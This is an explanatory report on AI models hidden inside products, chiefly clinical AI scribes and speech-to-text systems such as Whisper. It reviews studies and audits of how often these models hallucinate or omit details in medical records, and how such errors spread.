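# Overseeing AI models that people do not know are in use

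## What is a hidden model component, and who does not know about it?

An AI model inside a product or process is a *hidden model component* if someone who relies on the output does not know the model is there. An AI model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn one kind of input into another, for instance sound into text or a blurred picture into a sharper one. Companies build such models into products that few people would call AI, such as the software in which a doctor keeps notes, the camera in a phone, or the program a technician uses to prepare security footage for a trial. Some of the people who later depend on the notes, photographs or footage do not know that a model helped produce them.

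Under this definition, a model is hidden only relative to a particular person. A doctor who chose a transcription product knows that it contains a model, but the specialist who reads the resulting letter a month later may not. A model can be hidden without anyone intending to conceal it. Often everyone involved assumed that somebody else knew, or that it did not matter.

People in three positions may not know about a hidden model. The *operator* runs the product, like a doctor whose record software has gained a model since last month. Operators were usually present at the event being recorded and could recognize a mistake, but those who don't know about the model have little reason to look for the mistakes that models make. The *person described* is the patient in the note or the suspect in the interview transcript, who knows what they said but may never see what the software wrote. A *downstream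 reader*, such as the next doctor, an insurer or a judge, relies on the output later and was absent when the model produced it. This seems the weakest position, since such a reader has no memory of the event to check the output against.

### From a spoken sentence to a letter

Medicine is a good example because researchers have described each link of the chain. An *AI scribe* is a product that records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model (a model that generates text) to draft the clinical note. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) describes it for patients as a tool that listens in the background and produces a summary or a letter.

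In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician says aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot. That sentence then goes through a pipeline that Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) describe step by step in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*.

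The microphone produces an audio file. This is the *source recording*, the original audio, video or image that someone can check the output against. Neither the patient nor the clinician is at a disadvantage yet, since both have just heard the sentence. On a telephone call, though, the patient cannot see what is running on the clinician's desk.

Next, a *speech-to-text model* transcribes the recording, and the software marks who said what. Small mistakes at this step can greatly change the meaning. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that a patient's complaint becomes a finding if the software attributes it to the clinician, and a wrong word or number can change a drug or its dose. A clinician may review and correct the transcript, but the patient ordinarily does not see it.

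A language model then rewrites the transcript as a structured note, typically with separate sections for what the patient reports, what the clinician finds, the assessment and the plan. It works mainly from the transcript, not the audio, so errors from the speech-to-text model pass into the note, and the language model can add more. For the telephone call, one product returned a note with a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. In all, two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

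Such a passage is a *hallucination*, meaning output with no basis in the input. Fox and colleagues describe the general failure as history rewritten as examination, so the details of the rash may well come from the patient's own account, but the implication that a clinician looked at it has no basis. If the note had only left out the clinician's remark about being unable to examine, the error would have been an *omission*, meaning that something important in the input is missing from the output.

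Hallucinations and omissions require different kinds of checking. A clinician who reads "on examination" in a note and remembers that the consultation was by phone can catch the hallucination without any other source. To find an omission, a reader must remember the missing fact or go back to the recording, because nothing in the note signals that it is missing. This difference also affects how researchers count the errors. In an annotation by 50 doctors that Fox and colleagues cite, hallucinations were counted as a share of the sentences in the note, and omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcript.

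The experiment ended with the draft, but in a clinic the next step would be *sign-off*, a person's formal approval of model output before it becomes a record. At this point the clinician has the draft on the screen and a fresh memory of the call, and no one after them will have both. Sign-off also turns the passage about the rash from a software suggestion into a doctor's statement, in a part of the note that, according to Fox and colleagues, a later reader treats as observed fact.

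The note then goes into the electronic health record, where it can inform prescriptions, billing, insurance and later clinical decisions. According to the UK government, some of these tools can also draft letters to patients. A patient who receives one could object that nobody examined the rash, but only if the letter mentions the examination and the patient reads it closely. A skin specialist who opens the record sees findings and a colleague's name. The error may spread further when clinicians copy earlier notes into new ones, a risk Elsayed (2026) warns of in a literature review, *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*.

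By then the source recording may no longer exist. Consultations contain intimate material, and Elsayed sensibly recommends that clinics protect privacy by limiting how long they keep raw audio where feasible. But once the clinic deletes the audio, a downstream reader who becomes suspicious can check the note only against other people's memories.

### Why people do not notice the model

A company can add a model to a product after people have bought it. Samsung launched a set of AI features with its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024 and brought them to the older S23 series two months later. In TechRadar's *Samsung says millions are using Galaxy AI regularly despite surprising survey results*, a company representative said that over 200 million previous-generation devices had received the features. Samsung advertised them heavily, so they were not hidden, but a company could add an unadvertised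 model the same way. People tend to ask what a product contains when they buy it, and these owners would already have bought theirs.

Clinicians are in a similar position with software that someone else maintains. Elsayed observes that they are legally responsible for the accuracy of a note, while vendors control the system's design and model updates. An operator can therefore know that a model is present without knowing that it recently changed. Even people who check may not find out. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three products, so they had to label their notes by date.

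A product's brand can also hide the model inside it. A clinic buys an AI scribe from one company, which may have built it on another company's model, and unless the supplier's documentation names that model, the clinic knows only the seller's name. Jaiswal and colleagues write that the scribes spreading through India and other parts of the Global South are mostly developed or distilled from models built and validated on speech from richer countries. (To distill a model is to train a new one to imitate its output.) Consultations in India are often two minutes long and switch between languages, with a relative speaking for the patient. A buyer who does not know which model a scribe is based on is unlikely to ask how well it works in these conditions.

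Some hidden models took over a job from older software. Phones corrected spelling and dimmed their screens long before manufacturers used AI models for either, and doctors dictated notes long before AI scribes existed. When a feature looks and works much as it did before, nothing prompts users to wonder whether the software behind it has changed. The change matters because the new models make different mistakes. When older dictation software got a word wrong, it tended to leave a visibly odd sentence, whereas a language model can produce a fluent sentence that is false.

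Patients depend on what the clinic tells them. In many clinical settings, Elsayed finds, staff say only that recording "assists documentation", which is true, but a patient could reasonably take it to mean a tape recorder. The review summarizes other studies and does not count clinics, so it gives no figure for "many". The rules do not always require staff to discuss the technology with patients. NHS England's guidance does not require explicit consent for using scribes in a patient's own care, though it calls transparency essential, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

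### How many people are unaware?

The best-known figure comes from the polling company Gallup and the foundation Telescope. Gallup (2025) announced in January that nearly all Americans regularly use products with AI in them, "yet almost two-thirds are unaware they do so". The survey was sound. Gallup questioned 3,975 adults online between November 26 and December 4, 2024, drawn from a panel it recruits by random sampling, and weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error was at most 2.6 percentage points. Thirty-six percent said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, while 99 percent had used at least one of six common products. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists the six: navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media.

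The "two-thirds" appears to be what remains after subtracting the 36 percent. If so, it was inferred, not reported by respondents. Someone who knows that a streaming service uses AI to pick recommendations might still say no because they don't consider watching a film "using AI". The inference also counts every weather app as an AI product, whether or not the particular app uses AI. Ellyn Maese, a research consultant at Gallup, attributed the gap to "a lot of confusion" about what is AI and what is merely a computer program. Some of that confusion probably comes from the question itself.

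The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, using online panels that in most countries matched the adult population by age, gender and region. Respondents were asked whether they used social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants, and whether each technology used AI. For social media, which 90 percent of respondents used, 47 percent did not know that AI was involved. The overall figure was 36 percent, which matches the average of the results for the three technologies, so it does not mean that a third of people were wrong about all of them.

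Two further details make this study more useful than Gallup's headline. The researchers defined AI only after asking people about their understanding of it, so the answers reflect what respondents had in mind. In the 17 countries with comparable figures, 44 percent of respondents were unaware of the AI in social media in 2022, and 46 percent were unaware of it in 2024. Chatbots became famous between the two surveys, but the publicity seems to have taught people very little about other kinds of AI.

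Later surveys add limited evidence. Talker Research questioned 2,000 American adults online for Samsung, which published the results in January 2026. Of these, 51 percent did not think they used AI on their phones, but when shown a list of features, 86 percent turned out to use common AI tools daily. (Samsung's *AI is Already Revolutionizing the Mobile Phone Experience* (2026) gives 84 percent for the same result.) Many did not recognize AI in weather alerts (42 percent), call screening (35 percent) or autocorrect (34 percent). Samsung uses AI to sell its phones, so it benefits from a broad definition of AI. The list included automatic screen brightness, which on some phones may need only a light sensor, so respondents who said it was not AI could have been right.

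The Pew Research Center has the most recent data and a strong sample, though it measured something slightly different. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 how often they interact with AI, "just your impression". Thirty-four percent chose the lowest option, less often than several times a week, down from 50 percent two years earlier. When asked what kind of AI first comes to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, the most common answer, while 2 percent named virtual assistants and 1 percent named medical uses. Pew also asked owners of household devices whether theirs had AI, after explaining what AI might do in, for example, a thermostat. Only 4 percent of thermostat owners were unsure. But Pew could record only what owners believed, and even those who confidently said no may have been wrong.

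The Melbourne and KPMG figures are the most trustworthy of these results because the researchers asked directly about awareness, one product at a time. Depending on the product and the question, between a fifth and two-thirds of people do not recognize AI in software that they or their neighbors use every day. But all these results come from the general public and concern consumer technology, so they can't be used to estimate how many doctors are unaware of a model in their record software, or how many judges have read a machine-made transcript believing that a person typed it. The argument that unawareness is common among operators at work and downstream readers is based on the mechanisms above and individual incidents rather than a count.

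### The difference from a chatbot

Chatbots also make mistakes, and their users do not always check the answers. But users know that the answer came from a chatbot, and they can compare it with the question they typed, ask again or look elsewhere. People can also choose not to use chatbots, as about half of American adults do. When Gottfried and colleagues asked these non-users why, a majority said possible inaccuracy was at least part of the reason.

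People who know about a model may still not be careful with it, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers leave open whether people would behave differently if they knew how much AI their everyday tools contain. But people need to know about a model to doubt the right thing. A skin specialist who doesn't know about the model and finds the description of the rash odd may wonder whether a colleague misjudged it, but probably won't consider that nobody looked at the rash at all.

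## Why do speech-to-text models write words nobody said?

A speech-to-text model can write words nobody said because part of it predicts each word partly from the words before it, like the language model in a chatbot. When a recording contains little or no speech, that part can keep producing words anyway. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in Whisper, a model OpenAI released in 2022. Anyone can build Whisper into a product for free, so it is a likely component of products whose users don't know it is there. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reports that one version is downloaded roughly 4.6 million times a month, about eight times as often as its nearest open rival.

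### From sound to text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe how Whisper works. The software cuts a recording into 30-second pieces and turns each piece into a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with a new column every hundredth of a second. The first half of the model, the *encoder*, converts the chart into lists of numbers that summarize the sound. The second half, the *decoder*, writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a probability for everything it could write next, using the encoder's summary and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

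P(transcript | audio) = P(word 1 | audio) × P(word 2 | word 1, audio) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, audio) × …

In the simplest setting, the decoder takes the most probable token every time and stops when that token is the end marker.

The earlier words help the model when the sound is unclear. After "ten milligrams of", a mumbled word is more likely to be a drug name than a word that rhymes with it. But if nobody is speaking, the audio carries almost no information about the next word, so the model relies almost entirely on the earlier words. As Zolkepli explains, the decoder then writes fluent text because it was trained to.

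Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to produce a special marker for pieces of audio without speech, and the software can discard a piece if the marker is probable enough. This probability alone did not reliably identify silence, so they combined it with a measure of how probable the decoder's text was. The combined check can still miss silence, because the decoder can give a stock phrase a high probability when nobody is speaking. Whisper often writes text in these cases although it contains the information it would need to write nothing: *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that the decoder's internal values clearly separate speech from other sounds, even when it writes text it rates as probable for both.

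### Why "thanks for watching"?

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, and such transcripts contain words that are not in the audio. Many included the speaker's name, for example, so early versions of Whisper guessed names, almost always wrongly. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speakers' names.

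In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran 301,317 recordings without speech through large-v3, a later version of Whisper, and still got words from 40.3 percent of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth. Some were subtitle credits. The researchers trace such phrases to video transcripts in the training data. Presumably many videos end with music and a line of thanks, so the decoder learned to associate the two. A doctor would notice a subtitle credit in a patient's record, but "okay" and "I'm sorry" were also among the most common outputs, and either could pass for something the patient said.

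About 9 percent of the hallucinations involved loops, such as "City of New York City of New York". The decoder predicts each word from the text before it, so each repetition makes another more probable, and during silence there is no speech to interrupt the loop. Whisper can also pass text from one 30-second segment to the next, so a mistake can affect what follows. Radford and colleagues listed repeat loops and "complete hallucination" among the remaining errors in OpenAI's original Whisper paper.

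Hallucinations are much more likely when the gap in speech is longer. Barański and colleagues took 80 spoken recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They detected hallucinations in 0.3 percent of transcripts with one second of added sound and in 44.5 percent with 30 seconds. A clinician can easily go that long without speaking while examining a patient or typing.

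### The *Careless Whisper* test

The best-known figures come from *Careless Whisper* (2024), in which Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested the early version of Whisper that OpenAI offered as an online service in spring 2023. They used interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it harder to express oneself in speech. The interviewers had asked people to talk about their lives, retell fairy tales or describe pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

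To find invented text, researchers ran the same audio segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. In one segment, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts begin "Take the bread and add butter", which is slightly wrong. The April transcript then adds, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", while the May transcript adds instructions to take two or three sticks and "dip them both in the mixed egg wash". The invented recipe changes between runs because it has no matching speech to constrain the decoder, as the real words do.

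A program picked out segments whose two machine transcripts differed from each other by several words and had more words than the human transcript. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent.

Anyone who still has the recording can repeat this test, even without a correct transcript. But it misses any hallucination that comes out the same both times, so Koenecke and colleagues say their count is probably too low. It seems especially likely to miss hallucinated stock phrases.

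The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations, since many went wrong in both runs. The researchers classed 38 percent of the 312 as harmful. Of the 312, 19 percent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13 percent contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8 percent implied a false authority, for instance by thanking viewers or linking to a website. Some fell into more than one group. In one segment, the model added a "blood-soaked stroller" to a story about rescuing a father and a cat. "Harmful" here describes the text, not injuries to anyone, and it covers phrases such as "thank you for watching". In a medical or legal record, the invented names and health conditions are the most worrying because they look like ordinary content.

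Whisper hallucinated in 1.7 percent of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of segments from speakers without it. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics (1.8 against 1.1 percent). They suspected that pauses were a cause. On average, 41 percent of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15 percent for the control group, and in their statistical model more silence was associated with more hallucinations. But pauses probably explain only part of the gap, because the model's estimate implies that going from 15 to 41 percent silence raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28 percent, while the odds in the aphasia group were about 40 percent higher.

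In December 2023, the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Chance cannot explain such a drop, since the same segments had produced hallucinations in 312 of 374 attempts that spring. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the drop to an update in late November. The 1.4 percent rate is therefore a poor estimate for any later version.

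They also tested the 187 segments on products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison was biased against Whisper because they had selected the segments for Whisper's failures. Zolkepli's results show how much such selection matters: on clips chosen because one version of Whisper had looped, a closely related version looped only 17 percent of the time. Still, Whisper may well have been worse than its competitors. Engineers and researchers told the Associated Press that they had never seen another AI transcription tool hallucinate as much (republished in Fortune, 2024).

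### Fixes and their cost

A developer can use a speech detector, a small model that marks where someone is talking, to remove the silence from a recording before Whisper receives it. In a test by Barański and colleagues on speech with added noise, one detector cut the share of transcripts with detected hallucinations from 21.3 to 0.2 percent, while another cut it only to 12.5 percent. Detectors also mistake noise for speech. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy of 61 percent for a version of the better detector on a collection of environmental sounds.

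Wang and colleagues changed the decoder instead. Each of its layers has 20 attention heads, components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Whisper large-v3 originally wrote something for 99.97 percent of recordings of city noise. Switching off three of the heads reduced this to 24.1 percent. They then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three, using noise paired with empty transcripts. This reduced the rate to 15.5 percent and barely affected accuracy on audiobooks. When they retrained the whole decoder the same way, the hallucinations almost disappeared, but the model could no longer transcribe speech.

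These rates depend heavily on what researchers count. When Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 42 clips of quiet room sound, it produced words for 61.9 percent of them and some output, if only a full stop, for all of them. The rates also all come from recordings without speech, so they don't measure the share of consultations with an error.

A model can avoid hallucinations by writing less. This problem is common, and the failed retraining of the whole decoder is an extreme case. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It wrote words for only 16.7 percent of the silent clips, but it recovered 41 percent of short phrases spoken by synthetic voices, compared with 70 percent for large-v3. The fix replaced hallucinations with omissions, which are harder for a reader to notice.

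Zolkepli trained the model on silence and on synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that it would learn when to write them. The best version wrote words for 2.4 percent of the silent clips and recovered 83 percent of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48 percent of real-world recordings without voices, and its average error rate across 58 languages rose.

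Two other groups intervene while the model runs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, identified a pattern in the decoder's internal numbers that accompanies hallucinations and subtracted it whenever Whisper estimated that there might be no speech. The average hallucination rate on non-speech audio fell from 31.3 to 3.7 percent, but the system also rejected 0.4 to 10 percent of real speech, depending on the version and the test. They sensibly suggest marking doubtful passages for human review instead of deleting them. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, made a similar change in the encoder and reduced the rate for large-v3 from 86.9 to 27.3 percent.

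A fix only helps if the product's developer installs it. Some popular software for running Whisper on servers leaves out several of OpenAI's original safeguards, according to Zolkepli. The problem can also spread to models with other names. Developers often train new models on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the hallucinations, but the filter also removes the cases that could have taught the new model to write nothing when nobody speaks.

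### Do current models still do it?

Recent speech-to-text models still write words nobody said, though apparently much less on ordinary speech. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports for OpenAI that a new transcription model produced about 90 percent fewer hallucinations than the second version of Whisper in an internal test with noise and silence, but gives no absolute rate. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) compares recent models that combine an encoder with a large language model. They hallucinated in at most 0.014 percent of English samples, but the worst reached 1.8 percent when speakers switched between languages. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that two such models hallucinated at rates of up to 20 percent on noisy telephone calls but rarely on cleaner recordings.

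The clearest evidence that models other than Whisper also hallucinate comes from *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on recordings of companies' earnings calls. Three of the models were from the chipmaker Nvidia and are not versions of Whisper. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked any text that did not correspond to the sound. The seven models hallucinated in 21 to 44 percent of clips, and the three Nvidia models in 30 to 34 percent. The researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed most, so everyday rates should be far lower.

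Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for the weak point in two models with other designs. In both, skipping the last block of the encoder changed the transcript of nearly every recording, while skipping a middle block had little effect. The last block seems necessary to keep the text matched to the audio, though the researchers do not claim that this explains every hallucination outside the laboratory.

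Keyword lists are another source of invented words. Developers can give OpenAI's latest models a list of words to expect, such as the names of medications. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells them to check for "keyword hallucination", where the model inserts a listed word that nobody said. If a clinic supplied its drug list, the inserted word would be the name of a real drug, which is much harder to spot than a subtitle credit.

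### What word error rate leaves out

Developers usually describe accuracy with the *word error rate*. To calculate it, they compare the transcript with a correct one, add up the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divide by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a doctor says, "Take fifteen milligrams once a day with food." If the transcript of those eight words has "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the word error rate is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5 percent. If it has the right dose but drops the word "a", the rate is also 12.5 percent. The first mistake more than triples the dose, while the second doesn't change the meaning. In a consultation of 1,000 words with no other errors, either mistake would give a rate of 0.1 percent, which buyers would consider excellent.

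The measure also handles hallucinations badly. The April transcript of the bread and peanut butter segment has two substitutions and nine insertions for six spoken words, a rate of 183 percent, but it would barely change the average over hours of good transcription. The rate is undefined for a silent recording, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. In *HALAS*, Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in transcripts with rates as low as 6.25 percent. Koenecke and colleagues note that readers can often work out the right words from an ordinary mishearing, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", but have no such clue when the model invents a whole sentence.

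Current speech-to-text products score well on average, but their accuracy can vary widely between speakers. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports an error rate of 3.31 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe on one benchmark, or about 33 wrong words in every 1,000. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested commercial systems on people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech hard to understand. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an error rate of 0.9 percent for mild cases and 60 percent for severe ones.

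Some methods measure what matters in a clinic better than the overall word error rate does. *WER is Unaware* (2025) had annotators compare a patient's actual words with the transcript and judge whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and if so, how seriously. This is slow because someone with medical knowledge must judge every example. OpenAI's migration guide recommends a quicker step, which is to check names, medications and numbers separately from the overall rate.

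### A little noise in the consulting room

*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small changes in word error rate can hide large changes in safety. The researchers took 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of audio, and made several copies of each with different background noise. Whisper large-v3 transcribed every copy, and a language model turned each transcript into a structured note. Only the noise differed between copies, so the researchers could attribute any difference between the notes to it. Another language model, GPT-5.2, scored each note from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. Notes that scored 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning they contained an error that could plausibly put a patient at risk.

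With clean audio, the word error rate was 16.5 percent and 37 notes (13.6 percent) were unsafe. Mild noise, like that in an office or cafeteria, raised the word error rate only to 17.3 percent but doubled the number of unsafe notes to 74 (27.2 percent). With background voices, two-thirds of the notes were unsafe even at the lowest volume tested.

The researchers' examples show how a few words can change the meaning of a medical conversation. "The last two hours" became "the last two days", which makes an emergency look less urgent. A patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless was recorded as managing three or four steps. Another patient said they did not see a larger circular rash, but the transcript lost the "don't", so the note would record a symptom the patient had denied. In a fourth case, Whisper added a question about blood in the stool and the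 statement "I take Metformin" to a conversation about a sore ankle.

The absolute figures probably do not apply to real clinics. The researchers added the noise artificially and built the system themselves, with simpler Whisper settings than OpenAI recommends for long recordings. GPT-5.2 also helped prepare the list of facts it later used for scoring. The language model that drafted the notes also makes mistakes, so it must have caused some of the unsafe ones. The doubling is more convincing than either percentage, because each consultation served as its own comparison.

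Jiang and colleagues also tried adding a second step that removed important statements from the note unless the system could support them with an exact quotation from the transcript. In the loudest office and cafeteria noise, this lowered the share of unsafe notes from 40 to 33 percent. But it checks the note against the transcript, not the recording. If Whisper has already transcribed "two hours" as "two days", the system will find an exact quotation that supports the wrong duration.

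## How often do AI scribes put errors into medical records?

Published estimates of how many AI-drafted notes contain an error range from under a tenth to nearly all. Much of this spread arises because researchers define errors differently. The most detailed study of current products, the census by Fox and colleagues, found at least one error in 31.3 percent of notes under a strict standard. Doctors who write their own notes make mistakes too. Three studies compared the two kinds of note directly. Their results differ on which is better overall, but clinicians' notes scored higher for accuracy in all three.

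### What goes wrong between the transcript and the note

A scribe can make mistakes even with a perfect transcript, because its language model selects what to include in the note and how firmly to state it. In the census, Fox and colleagues played recordings to two of the products, Scribes B and C, but gave Scribe A the written transcript, so Scribe A's errors could not come from speech recognition. Of its 282 notes, 60 (21.3 percent) contained at least one error.

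Scribe A's most common error was to omit the diagnosis. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis, so the next doctor would not see the reason for the advice.

Language models also record things that the doctor only considered. In one consultation, a clinician proposes a thumb spica (a splint for the thumb) and immediately takes it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made the same mistake. The words were in the transcript, so this is not an ordinary hallucination, and Fox and colleagues could not fit it into any category from earlier research. They saw it in only one consultation, so nobody knows how common it is. All three products made a similar error, writing up plans as if they had already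 happened. One note records a heart tracing that reception still had to book, and another records a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

Wrong drug names are harder to trace to one step. Scribe C replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody mentioned. It also changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an allergy tablet. Since Scribe C worked from audio, either error could have started with a misheard word. Scribe B recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol, which was up to two 500-milligram tablets four times a day.

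The products sometimes filled gaps in the recording with invented details. Scribe C recorded one patient's name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, because the real name was inaudible. More dangerously, Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so this error could lead someone to withhold it. The invented examination of a rash over the phone was one of 42 findings from ten remote consultations.

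### How the census counted errors

From the 142 consultations, Fox and colleagues collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. They then used language models to search for errors, in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, read every note twelve times. Eleven of these passes each looked for one known type of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
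2. The same model rated how important each candidate was. The researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high.
3. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so. When they disagreed, a third model decided.

Only 618 candidate errors remained, about one in ten. They came from 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of the notes (95 percent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). Several passes could find the same error, so there were fewer than 618 distinct errors, perhaps 265 by one of the researchers' estimates. This double counting does not affect the share of notes with an error.

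Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings. The other, who was not involved in the study, upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. The models may have rejected many real errors, in which case 31.3 percent is too low, or clinicians who are shown a possible error may tend to agree that it is one. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are too small and one-sided to settle this.

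The consultations also differ from those in a normal clinic. Of the 142, 57 were recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American ones. The researchers wrote the other 40 scenarios themselves and planted difficult details in 30 of them. Leaving out these 40 would raise the overall error rate, because they produced errors in only 18.3 percent of notes, compared with 43.4 percent for the recorded British consultations.

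A more serious limitation is that the products had no access to a patient record. In many clinics, the scribe would get the patient's name and sex from the record and would know the date of the visit. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 percent. The researchers also work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They published their instructions and all 618 findings, but not the notes, because the products' terms of use restrict republication.

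### From 28 to 97 percent

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the strictness of their instruction affected the result. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors, and told it to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model accepted 79.0 percent of these candidates under this more lenient instruction, compared with 9.3 percent under the strict one.

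For a clinic that writes 20 notes a day, and whose consultations resemble those in the study, the results would look like this:

| Standard | Share of notes with an error | Notes per day, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models and the tiebreaker, strict | 27.8% | 5 or 6 |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 54.8% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient | 96.5% | 19 |

The number of corrections varies even more. For the same notes, the strict panel accepted 1.2 findings per note, or 24 a day for this clinic, while the lenient review accepted 8.9, or 178 a day (with some errors counted more than once). The higher figures are more useful to a manager who wants to know how many notes need any correction. The strict figures are closer to the number of notes with a clear and important error, although the clinicians' checks suggest that they leave some out.

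A vendor's error rate means little unless the buyer knows how the vendor counted errors. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's test in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the vendor's notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2 percent of the same notes. Buyers often cannot compare scribes' error rates. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed staff at four organizations that build or deploy scribes in India and found that each had its own private way of testing them.

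### The Ontario tests

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave the same test to every company that wanted a place on its list of approved scribes. It sent each company two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) made the results widely known in May 2026.

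All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with errors. Nine vendors' notes contained fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy, blood tests that nobody had ordered, or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve vendors' notes listed a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen vendors' notes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two conversations, including six whose notes missed them in both.

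These figures show how many products made a certain mistake at least once, not how often they make it. A product that got a drug wrong in one of two test conversations might do so in half of all consultations or very rarely. The test may also have made the products look more accurate than they are. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited them, so a company could have run the recording several times and sent in the best result. The Auditor General found no evidence that anyone did this.

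The vendor scoring is at least as troubling as the errors. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or about 4 percent, while a company's presence in Ontario was worth 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A company needed 371 points in total but no minimum in any category, so it could have won approval with a zero for accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the advice to give accuracy more weight in future, but it agreed to set minimum scores and consider live demonstrations.

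The province's procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors came from testing, not real use, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). The argument about testing is weak because the province later approved these same products for doctors. Crawford also said that doctors who use scribes save five to seven hours a week, according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME, so scribes were in use. His argument about final decisions depends on whether doctors catch the errors, which the tests did not measure.

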